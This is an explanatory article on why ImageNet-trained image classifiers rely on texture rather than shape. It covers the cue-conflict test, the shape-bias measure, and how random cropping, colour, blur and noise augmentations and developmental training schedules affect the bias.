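# Why image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely on texture

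## What texture bias is and how it was found

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier to label an object by its surface pattern when its surface and outline belong to different classes. The usual example is a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, assigns 63.9% of its probability to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to the indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to the black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. The picture and numbers come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which compared four networks with human observers on the same images. Researchers still mostly use this test to measure the bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, although they want to replace it.

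### ImageNet and the standard training recipe

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, though in this literature the name nearly always means the part used in a yearly image-recognition competition from 2010 onwards. Since 2012 that part has had 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 per class, and another 50,000 for checking accuracy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They took class names from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, searched for them on Flickr and other search engines in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. A hand check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling errors. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows other things too. Some classes are broad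 and others very narrow, including 120 dog breeds.

The classifiers are convolutional networks. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of pixels. The network applies the same weights across the whole image, producing a map of where a small pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer does the same to the maps from the layer before it. A unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, grows with each layer. The network combines the final maps into 1,000 probabilities, one per class. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly after every batch of photographs to raise the probability of the correct label. This is supervised training, because people supplied the labels. Self-supervised training, also called unsupervised, takes its targets from the images themselves, for example by rotating a photograph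 and having the network predict the angle.

Networks usually train on random crops of photographs. This random-resized crop is the main part of standard augmentation, which randomly changes the training images but keeps their labels. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) give the usual settings in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. A program cuts out a rectangle that covers 8% to 100% of the photograph's area and is 0.75 to 1.33 times as wide as it is tall, then rescales it to 224 by 224 pixels. It also flips some of the images left to right. Every pass through the data uses new crops, and a typical run makes 90 passes. Because the program draws the area uniformly from that range, about a quarter of the crops cover less than a third of the photograph. A network may therefore receive the label "tabby cat" with the whole animal on one pass and with a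 patch of its flank on another.

### The cue-conflict test

Before 2018, the common account was that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. A few results did not fit this account. Networks could still classify images after researchers had destroyed the overall layout, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but leave out its texture.

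Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture from images. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and converted them to greyscale, black silhouettes and edge drawings. Networks classified the greyscale versions as well as people did, but fell well behind people on silhouettes and further behind on edge drawings. Reliance on texture could explain these results, but so could unfamiliar image statistics, since the networks had trained only on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images with more natural statistics that could defensibly be classified in two ways.

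They made these images using style transfer, a technique that Leon Gatys and colleagues had published in 2016. The program runs two photographs through a trained convolutional network. For the first, it records how the network's units respond at each position, which captures what is where. For the second, it records how strongly each pair of pattern detectors responds together, averaged over all positions, which captures the mix of patterns but discards their locations. It then gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses at each position match those of the first photograph and its averaged pair responses match those of the second. The result is a cue-conflict image, which has the shape of one class and the texture of another.

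"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same wherever one samples it. It defines shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. Skin or fur can serve as the texture for an animal. For manufactured objects, the researchers used photographs of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles for the "bottle" texture. They had 48 texture photographs to combine with 160 objects. They used only photographs that all four networks classified correctly, since a texture that a network can't recognise couldn't show whether the network prefers texture or shape. From 7,680 possible combinations they generated 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class. Eighty of these pair a class with itself, so their shape and texture don't conflict,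 which leaves 1,200 for the analysis.

Comparing networks with people also requires a common set of answers, because few people can tell a hundred breeds of dog apart. The test uses 16 everyday classes from an earlier study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018): animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Each everyday class covers the fine classes, out of ImageNet's 1,000, that are grouped under it in WordNet. The network's answer is the everyday class whose fine classes have the highest total probability.

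Summing the probabilities favors broad classes that contain many fine classes. If a network has no evidence and spreads its probability evenly, "dog" gets the highest total because it contains the most. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) instead average the probabilities within each broad class, which gives all sixteen the same starting weight. By their count, the sixteen classes cover only 227 of the 1,000 fine classes. The other 773 are ignored, so an image that the network would have called an indri still receives one of the sixteen answers. Kim and colleagues found that this restriction raises both the shape score and the texture score.

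Ten people judged the cue-conflict images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt the brain's feedback processing, which has no equivalent in these networks. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture of the image, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It was 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Very deep, very wide and very compact networks gave similar results, and so did a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, so the effect is not limited to ImageNet. Another group of people, told to ignore shape and click on the texture, still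 favoured shape substantially. In a control experiment that filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, the networks' texture bias was weaker, though the experimenters thought these images were harder to interpret.

The exact percentages depend on the training run. The same group later tested versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 from another software library, trained with random crops, and got 25.3% and 9.2% respectively, according to Hermann and colleagues. The two versions of AlexNet differ by nearly 18 points, which is as large as many of the effects reported in later papers, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

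### Shape match, texture match and shape bias

Three quantities describe the result of the test. Shape match is the percentage of cue-conflict images that a model labels by their shape class. Texture match is the percentage that it labels by their texture class. Shape bias is the share of shape among those two kinds of answer:

shape bias = shape match / (shape match + texture match)

A model with a shape bias below 50% counts as texture-biased. The baseline ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues had a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. This ratio excludes the remaining 39.9% of images, which the network assigned to some third class. It also doesn't show how low the shape match is in absolute terms, at less than twice the 6.25% expected from random guessing among sixteen classes.

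Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because shape match goes up, or because texture match goes down while the network gets no better at shape. Three comparisons from Hermann and colleagues show how different these two cases are.

| Network and change in training | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet v2, from random crops to a fixed central crop | 15.1% → 19.8% | 50.2% → 51.2% | 23.1% → 27.9% |
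| ResNet-50, from supervised training to predicting rotations | 13.5% → 14.2% | 48.2% → 29.8% | 21.9% → 32.3% |
| AlexNet, from supervised training to matching altered copies of a photograph | 17.5% → 12.6% | 41.2% → 29.5% | 29.8% → 29.9% |

In the top row, the gain in shape bias comes entirely from higher shape match. The rotation network's shape bias rose more, by over ten points, but almost entirely because its texture match fell. If texture match had stayed at 48.2%, shape bias would have risen only from 21.9% to 22.8%. For the AlexNet in the bottom row, shape match and texture match fell by nearly the same proportion, so its shape bias stayed the same.

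Kim and colleagues point out that a model that matches shape on 8% of images and texture on 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that matches them on 80% and 20%. In *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) note that even a single correct shape answer gives a shape bias of 100% if there are no texture answers. They also tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights. It matched the shape on 5.75% of the images, about the rate of guessing, yet its shape bias was 46.6%, higher than that of any of the four trained networks in the original experiment. Guesses land on the shape class and the texture class about equally often, so a value near 50% can indicate balanced use of both cues or use of neither. Across more than 100 trained models, Doshi and colleagues found that losses in texture match accounted for at least as much of the rise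 in shape bias as gains in shape match did.

So showing that a change in training made a network rely more on shape requires the two match scores as well as the ratio. A smaller complication is that papers combine results differently. Hermann and colleagues pool all the images, whereas *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but reports the median over the classes.

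### From the measurement to the question of cause

Geirhos and colleagues also applied the style of a randomly chosen painting to each ImageNet photograph, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. This showed that the architecture can learn to classify by shape, so the question became why training on the original photographs leads it to rely on texture.

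Researchers have proposed several causes of texture bias. Random-resized cropping may remove an object's outline but leave its surface visible. The training photographs may vary so little in lighting, colour and sharpness that fine surface detail remains a reliable cue to the class. ImageNet's content and labels may also make texture useful, for instance because classifiers must distinguish between dogs of similar build. The architecture may favour local patterns because convolution works on small patches. The supervised objective may contribute, in which case training without labels should reduce the bias. Networks may also learn whichever cue is easier to extract, even when shape and texture predict the label equally well. Finally, part of the effect may come from the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that cue-conflict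 images carry the texture across the background as well as the object.

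## The case that random cropping removes shape

Random-resized cropping interferes with an object's outline more directly than any other step in the standard training recipe. Hermann and Kornblith (2019), in *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed that it biases networks towards texture, and tested the idea on four architectures. That paper is the first version of the study they published with Ting Chen in 2020.

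### How a crop could favour texture

Many ImageNet photographs show one large object near the middle of the frame, so random crops often cut through it. The visible outline of a cat then changes from one training pass to the next, while its fur looks much the same in any crop that lands on the animal. A network that recognises cats by their fur will be right on nearly all of these crops, but one that relies on the outline will fail whenever the crop cuts it off. Training strengthens the features that reduce error across all the crops, so it should favour fur over outline.

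The crop sizes suggest how often this could happen. With the standard settings, crops cover between 8% and 100% of the photograph, and 54% on average. A crop of average area has sides about 73% as long as the photograph's, and the smallest crops have sides only 28% as long. If a square object is centred in a square photograph and covers a third of it, a square crop with sides longer than 79% of the photograph's always contains the whole object. A square crop with sides shorter than 58% never does, and between those sizes it depends on the crop's position. Averaged over all sizes and positions, 49% of square crops contain the whole object. If the object covers 64% of the photograph, only 25% do.

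A third is a realistic size. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that 96,051 boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs cover 33% of the image on average. That average includes minor objects, so the main objects are probably larger and lose part of their outline more often.

*Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) compares random crops with the boxes around labelled objects. About 8% of crops missed the object entirely, so the network could only connect the label with the background. Only 23.5% of crops matched the box well, with an overlap of more than half the area that crop and box covered together. Crops cut objects less often than this second figure suggests, because a crop that shows a small object whole, with plenty of background, also counts as a poor match.

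### Networks trained with and without random crops

If the hypothesis is right, a network that always sees the same large central view should rely more on shape. Hermann and Kornblith trained four networks on ImageNet, once with random crops and once with a fixed central crop, and then tested them on the cue-conflict images. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for random crops and the second is for centre crops.

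| Network | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% → 19.3% | 41.8% → 32.1% | 28.2% → 37.5% | 56.4% → 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 7.6% → 10.7% | 60.1% → 57.1% | 11.2% → 15.8% | 71.8% → 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 (2019 version) | 12.2% → 15.7% | 44.0% → 44.9% | 21.7% → 25.9% | 76.3% → 70.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15.1% → 19.8% | 50.2% → 51.2% | 23.1% → 27.9% | 80.3% → 77.3% |

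Shape bias was higher with centre crops in all four networks, by between 4 and 9 points. Shape match was also higher, by 3 to 5 points, and this is the better evidence because the hypothesis is that cropping makes shape harder to use. Texture match rose in some networks and fell in others. AlexNet had the largest gain in shape bias, but most of that gain came from giving fewer texture answers. If its texture match had stayed at 41.8%, its shape bias would have reached only 31.6%.

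Random cropping lowers shape bias in every comparison, but the size of the effect depends on the training run and is uncertain by a factor of about two for ResNet-50. For the 2020 version of the study, Hermann and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with different code, in batches of 4,096 photographs. Its shape bias was 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with centre crops, a gap of 8.9 points, compared with 4.2 in the earlier version. Centre crops also reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Another centre-crop ResNet-50, trained without mirror-image flips, had a shape bias of 25.2%.

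The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the gap between networks trained with random crops and those trained with centre crops. Hermann and colleagues tested each network at the checkpoint with the best ImageNet accuracy. For Inception-ResNet v2, this came after 122 passes through the data with random crops but only 58 with centre crops, so they also measured shape match and shape bias during training. The centre-crop version scored higher on both at every point they measured.

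The same curves also suggest that cropping is not the whole explanation, because the network picked up texture first even when every photograph kept the same framing. With centre crops, texture match peaked after 6 passes and shape match after about 48, compared with 8 and about 50 with random crops.

### Lost outlines or unfamiliar sizes

Random cropping doesn't only cut objects. It also enlarges what is left, because the program rescales every crop to the same number of pixels. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out what this does to the apparent size of objects. If a crop's sides are a fraction σ of the photograph's sides, rescaling makes the object 1/σ times larger than it would be if the whole photograph filled the frame. The usual test procedure shrinks or enlarges the photograph to slightly more than the input size and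 cuts out the middle, which enlarges the object by a factor of about 1.15. The two sizes are then related by

size at test / size in training ≈ 1.15 × σ

With standard cropping, σ runs from 0.28 to 1. Touvron and colleagues estimate that an object looks on average about 0.80 times as large at test as in training, and at the extreme only a third as large. Convolutional networks have no built-in way to recognise an object at a new size, so they must learn each size from examples.

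This matters for the cue-conflict results, because Hermann and colleagues tested the networks on uncropped images. The factor of 1.15 then drops out, and the average ratio falls to about 0.71, provided the objects fill as much of the frame as they do in ImageNet. A random-crop network might therefore miss some shapes because they are smaller than those it saw in training, even if it learned shape perfectly well. The mismatch lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs. Touvron and colleagues raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 77.0% to 78.4% by testing it on larger versions of the images, 288 pixels wide instead of 224. But in an ordinary photograph the right texture could make up for a shape at the wrong size, and it can't do so in a cue-conflict image, where the texture points to a different class.

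Hermann and colleagues also varied the minimum crop area for ResNet-50, raising it from 8% to 16%, 32%, 48% and 64% while keeping the other settings fixed. As the minimum area increased, shape bias rose and ImageNet accuracy fell. They plotted these results but didn't list the numbers. The hypothesis predicts a graded effect like this, but the sweep can't distinguish the effect of lost outlines from that of unfamiliar sizes, as the geometric calculations below show. The third column uses the same square object as before, covering a third of the photograph, and the last column gives the average of σ.

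| Minimum crop area | Average crop area | Crops that contain the whole object | Size at test / size in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 54% | 49% | 0.71 |
| 16% | 58% | 54% | 0.74 |
| 32% | 66% | 66% | 0.80 |
| 48% | 74% | 85% | 0.86 |
| 64% | 82% | 100% | 0.90 |

Both columns improve together. Real crops also vary in proportions, so some would still cut the object even at a 64% minimum. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) describes raising the minimum to 30% purely as a way to reduce the size mismatch. This change brings the average training crop to 65% of the photograph, closer to the 77% that the usual test crop covers.

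A result in the 2020 study helps separate the effect of hiding part of an object from the effect of enlarging the rest. Cutout is an augmentation that blanks out a random patch of the image, so it hides part of the object without changing its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on centre crops without flips and applied Cutout to half the images. Shape match fell from 15.2% to 12.1%, texture match rose from 45.1% to 47.4%, and shape bias fell from 25.2% to 20.3%. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Random crops produced the same pattern, but object size can't be the reason for it with Cutout.

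Rotating the training images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees lowered shape bias even more, to 19.1%, although rotation removes nothing. Turning a chair upside down changes the outline that the network's pattern detectors respond to, but the wood grain looks much the same. So the hypothesis probably needs to be slightly broader. A network may come to favour texture whenever training makes an object's outline vary more than its surface, whether by cutting, covering or turning the object. Random changes of colour moved the same network towards shape, so not all added variety has this effect.

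### The small crops of SwAV

Another test comes from self-supervised learning, where some methods use much smaller crops. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) introduced SwAV, which sorts images into clusters during training and has the network predict from one view of a photograph which cluster another view of it belongs to. Two of the views are large, covering 14% to 100% of the photograph. The others, usually six, are small crops covering 5% to 14%. A small crop may show only a patch of an animal's flank, yet the network must assign it to the same cluster as a view of the whole animal, even though texture is often all the two views have in common.

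In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) measured the shape bias of ResNet-50s trained with SwAV and with two other self-supervised methods, MoCo-v2 and BYOL, which use only two large views.

| Training method | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 22.1% |
| MoCo-v2 | 28.8% |
| BYOL | 27.6% |
| SwAV, with small crops | 17.0% |
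| SwAV, without small crops | 27.4% |

Of the three self-supervised methods, only SwAV had a lower shape bias than the supervised network. Removing its small crops raised its shape bias by 10.4 points, to about the same level as the other two. That difference is larger than any between random and centre crops in the supervised experiments. When Ryali and colleagues kept the small crops but pasted random backgrounds behind the objects during SwAV training, shape bias rose only to 19.4%.

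The comparison also nearly controls for object size, though the paper doesn't discuss this. SwAV rescales its large views to 224 pixels but its small crops to only 96. With the published settings, this nearly cancels the extra enlargement that comes from cropping a smaller region, so an object appears on average at almost the same size in both kinds of view. Adding the small crops therefore shows the network many more fragments of objects without making the objects look larger. If the small crops do cause the drop in shape bias, unfamiliar object sizes are unlikely to be the reason.

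The comparison isn't fully controlled, however. The model without small crops, which SwAV's developers had released, was trained for 400 passes through the data, while the one with small crops was trained for 800. Ryali and colleagues report only shape bias for these models, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from better shape match and how much from fewer texture answers.

More recent work complicates the picture. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, removed the eight small crops from DINO, a related method. They used a vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another instead of applying convolutions. Without the small crops, the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification on ImageNet fell from 79.1% to 72.4%. They also tested whether the network could match corresponding points on different objects of the same kind, such as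 the same part of two cars. It matched 32.0% of points correctly with small crops and 31.2% without.

Removing small crops didn't improve this matching, though one might expect it to if small crops kept a network from learning how objects are put together. But Sunagad and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, and a network could match many of the points by local appearance. Their result is compatible with small crops changing which cues a classifier uses while leaving what it has learned about object parts mostly intact.

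### How much of the bias cropping explains

All the centre-crop networks still preferred texture. AlexNet had the highest shape bias among them, at 37.5%. For the ResNet-50 in the 2020 study, which showed the larger effect, switching to centre crops narrowed the 76-point gap in shape bias between the network and people by 8.9 points. Shape match also stayed below 20% in all four networks of the original comparison, so removing random crops didn't make any of them good at recognising shape when the texture disagreed.

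Cropping may matter more in combination with other changes to the training images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images whose appearance had been changed in several ways, such as by altering colours. When they also raised the minimum crop area to 64%, shape bias rose from 36.1% to 48.7%. This 12.6-point gain was larger than the one they got by removing random crops entirely from ordinary training. A plausible explanation is that keeping the outline intact helps most when surface appearance predicts the class less reliably.

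Training with centre crops could also distort the comparison, because the network sees nearly the same images on every pass and can memorise more of them. Accuracy dropped by between 3 and 9 points. It's unclear how this affects shape bias, but the little evidence there is suggests that the loss of variety isn't what raised it. Removing flips as well makes the training images even more repetitive, and the ResNet-50 trained that way had a lower shape bias than the one trained with flips (25.2% against 28.4%). Higher accuracy also went with higher shape bias among the 16 high-performing architectures that Hermann and Kornblith compared, so a loss of accuracy would not be expected to raise it.

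No one seems to have directly repeated the comparison between random and centre crops since 2023, but crop settings still matter when interpreting newer work. Burgert and colleagues, who dispute that these networks are texture-biased, trained their own ResNet-50s with crops covering 30% to 100% of the image, or 65% on average. The sweep suggests that such networks would rely somewhat more on shape than ones trained with the standard 8% minimum, so the results for them don't carry over directly to networks trained with the usual recipe.

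The choice of test may matter even more. Kim and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but only 0.49 on their revised test, where 0.5 means no preference. If the revised test is the better measure, this network is roughly balanced between texture and shape despite being trained with random cropping. Scoring a ResNet-50 trained on centre crops on the same test would show whether random cropping still shifts that balance.

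## The case that training images vary too little in appearance

Most of ImageNet's pictures are sharp and well lit, so fine surface patterns such as fur or wood grain are visible in almost every training image, and a network has little need to learn anything else. Random cropping changes how much of an object is visible but leaves its surface as sharp as before. Hermann and colleagues suggested that this lack of variety contributes to texture bias, since people see objects under much more varied lighting.

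Human vision is also blurrier than it seems. Jang and Tong (2024) point out in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* that the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Objects nearer or farther away than the one in focus are blurred, and the lens takes a moment to refocus when the gaze shifts to a different distance. Someone learning to recognise dogs must therefore often do so without seeing the fur in detail.

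If this explanation is right, making fine texture a less reliable cue in the training photographs should lead a network to rely more on shape, even with the same random cropping.

### How the alterations affect texture and outline

Hermann and colleagues tried four alterations of this kind. Colour distortion randomly shifts an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sometimes removes the colour altogether. This makes only the colour part of texture less useful. A tabby cat's contours and fur pattern stay in place, but an orange coat no longer reliably indicates a tabby.

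Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve whose width, σ, sets the strength of the blur. A pattern that repeats every p pixels keeps this fraction of its contrast:

exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

A Gaussian blur with a σ of 4 pixels removes more than 99% of the contrast from stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, but only 5% from a structure that repeats every 80 pixels. Fur becomes a smooth tone, while the animal's outline softens but stays in place.

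Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to every pixel. This noise hides fine texture, which consists largely of small differences between neighbouring pixels. An outline extends over many more pixels, and averaging n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so a network that combines evidence along the whole outline can still detect it.

Sobel filtering measures how abruptly brightness changes at each point and produces a picture of the edges. It removes colour and smooth shading but keeps the outline, along with hairs, stripes and wood grain, because they are edges too. It therefore seems the least suited of the four alterations to separating shape from texture.

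### One alteration at a time

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 90 passes over the training data with standard random crops, applying one alteration to a random half of the images. They also tried rotation and Cutout, which don't change an object's surface appearance.

| Alteration | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
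| Rotation | 10.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| Cutout | 12.3% | 45.2% | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Sobel filtering | 12.8% | 38.9% | 24.8% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 14.1% | 41.7% | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 75.6% |

All four changes to appearance raised shape bias by at least 5 points, while rotation and Cutout barely changed it. Noise had the largest effect and raised shape match by 5.5 points, but part of the gain in shape bias came from fewer texture answers. If texture match had stayed at 48.4%, shape bias would have reached only 26.2%. Colour distortion produced a smaller gain without reducing accuracy.

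Sobel filtering, by contrast, raised shape match by only 1.1 points. If texture match had not changed, shape bias would have been 20.9%. About three quarters of the filter's apparent effect on shape bias comes from fewer answers that match the texture. This is expected, because the filter preserves the edges within a texture but discards its colour and shading.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with centre crops and no flips. Rotation and Cutout lowered shape bias, but most of the changes to appearance raised it.

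| Alteration, with centre crops | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 45.1% | 25.2% | 69.7% |
| Sobel filtering | 14.4% | 42.9% | 25.1% | 52.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 17.4% | 41.5% | 29.6% | 68.6% |
| Colour distortion | 19.9% | 39.9% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.2% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 67.7% |

The paper describes the effects as stronger with centre crops, which is true of noise, which added 17.0 points instead of 11.2, and colour distortion, which added 8.1 instead of 6.3. But blur added slightly less than before, and Sobel filtering added nothing and cut accuracy by 17 points.

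Networks can still learn shape well from edges. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that a network trained on edge maps was more shape-biased than networks trained on ordinary or stylized photographs. This result may differ from that of the Sobel experiment because this network trained only on edge maps, whereas half of the images in the Sobel experiment kept their ordinary texture.

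### The combined recipe and its cost

Hermann and colleagues then returned to random crops and added the alterations one at a time, so each row below includes all the alterations from the rows above it. The last two columns give accuracy on two other test sets, ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of the ImageNet classes) and Stylized ImageNet (photographs given the surface style of paintings).

| Training | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches | Stylized |
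|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + Gaussian blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + Gaussian noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + minimum crop of 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + stronger augmentation | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
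| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Colour distortion raised shape bias by 6.3 points, blur by another 4.9 and noise by 5.4. Hermann and colleagues call these effects additive, but together they came to 16.6 points, less than the 23.2 that the three separate gains would add up to. The alterations probably overlap, since blur and noise both obscure fine detail. (The match scores in the blur row are identical to those for noise alone in the earlier table, although the accuracy differs. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

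Larger crops then added 12.6 points, the largest single gain. Stronger augmentation, which altered each image with a probability of 75% instead of 50%, added 6.5 points and took the network past the halfway mark. Training for 270 passes instead of 90 added the final 7.0 points.

Over the whole recipe, shape match more than tripled while texture match roughly halved. The share of images that the network assigned to a class matching neither the shape nor the texture hardly changed, falling from 39.9% to 38.4%. So on balance, the network replaced texture answers with shape answers, rather than simply losing its ability to recognise textures and guessing.

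ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points, probably because some classes, such as similar dog breeds, differ mainly in surface detail. The three changes to appearance accounted for only 0.7 points of the drop, and the three later steps for the other 4.8. Hermann and colleagues found a similar trade-off in networks trained on stylized images, so using milder alterations didn't avoid it.

The gains on the other test sets came earlier. Accuracy on sketches rose by 8.1 points overall, and colour distortion accounted for 5.7 of those points. Accuracy on stylized images nearly doubled, though from a very low level. The last two steps raised shape bias by 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches dropped slightly and accuracy on stylized images rose by only 0.4 points. In those steps, the network came to favour shape more often on cue-conflict images without getting noticeably better at recognising objects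 that lacked their usual texture.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Shape bias can also change when the training images stay the same. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 1,000 photographs from each of the sixteen everyday classes, varying the learning rate and weight decay. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the network's weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update. They averaged three runs for each combination of settings and left out combinations with accuracy below 70%.

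Higher values of both settings went with higher shape match and shape bias. Shape match was highest at the highest learning rate that still trained the network reliably, while texture match was highest at the lowest rate tested. Accuracy depended mostly on the product of the two settings and little on the learning rate alone. Two networks with similar accuracy could therefore differ in how much they relied on shape.

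Hermann and colleagues conjecture that a high learning rate works somewhat like noise in the images. Each update uses a small random batch of photographs, so its direction differs from the one the full collection would give, and a higher learning rate makes these random deviations larger. Hermann and colleagues didn't test this idea separately. Changing the batch size would be one way to do so, because larger batches average out the randomness without changing the photographs.

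### Training with blurred photographs

Blur is the alteration with the clearest counterpart in human vision, and the results for it vary widely. Jang and Tong obtained the largest effect. They trained three versions of each of eight convolutional networks on ImageNet, one with clear images only, one with weak blur and one with strong blur. They based the weak blur on an estimate of how blurred an object is just before someone looks at it, using eye-tracking measurements from people doing everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. In this version 69.4% of the images stayed clear, and most of the others had a σ of 1 pixel. The strong-blur version, meant to reflect the low resolution of peripheral vision, used σ values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, so four out of five images were blurred.

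Training with weak blur produced a small shift towards shape in all 16 classes. With strong blur, shape bias rose above 60%. Jang and Tong also measured how each unit in the networks responded to stripes of different widths. Units in networks trained on clear images responded most to fine stripes, while those in networks trained with strong blur responded most to the coarsest. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which sharp training images lead a network to rely on fine detail.

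Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) found a much smaller effect in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. They trained AlexNet on the sixteen everyday classes and blurred half the images with a σ of 4 pixels. Shape bias rose slightly but stayed far below the human level. Varying σ between 0 and 4 made no significant difference, and ResNet-50 and VGG-16 behaved similarly. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, blur had little effect on shape bias, though those networks could barely classify the cue-conflict images by shape or texture.

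They also covered alternate tiles of each photograph in grey, which hides local detail but preserves the overall layout. People can still recognise the objects in such images well. Networks trained on blurred images did no better on them than networks trained on sharp images, so learning to recognise blurred objects hadn't taught them to use the layout as people do.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Jang and Tong used blur up to twice as strong, and on more of the images. They also converted every image to greyscale and used no random crops, whereas Yoshihara and colleagues kept colour and random crops. Hermann and colleagues found that removing random crops and making colour less reliable each raised shape bias. Strong blur may therefore have had such a large effect partly because little else in the training favoured texture. Greyscale and framing can't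 account for the result without the blur, because Jang and Tong's networks trained on clear images had the same greyscale and framing and were still strongly texture-biased.

The order of the images could matter too, since infants see poorly at first and more sharply later. Early results gave little support for copying this order. When Yoshihara and colleagues started with blurred images and gradually made them sharp, shape bias rose less than when they mixed blurred and sharp images throughout. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) reports that a network trained on a mixture for 500 passes was more accurate than one given an extra 250 passes on blurred images beforehand.

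### A developmental visual diet

The largest effects come from a training schedule that imitates how several aspects of eyesight develop, including sharpness. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how eyesight changes from birth to the age of 25 and used them to alter training images according to a simulated age. As this age increases during training, the images become sharper and more colourful and show more faint detail.

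Their pipeline treats the three aspects of vision separately. It simulates acuity, the ability to resolve fine detail, with Gaussian blur. For an image 224 pixels wide, the blur has a σ of about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600, close to a newborn's, and 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity. For colour, the pipeline mixes each image with a greyscale copy, starting with full greyscale and ending with full colour.

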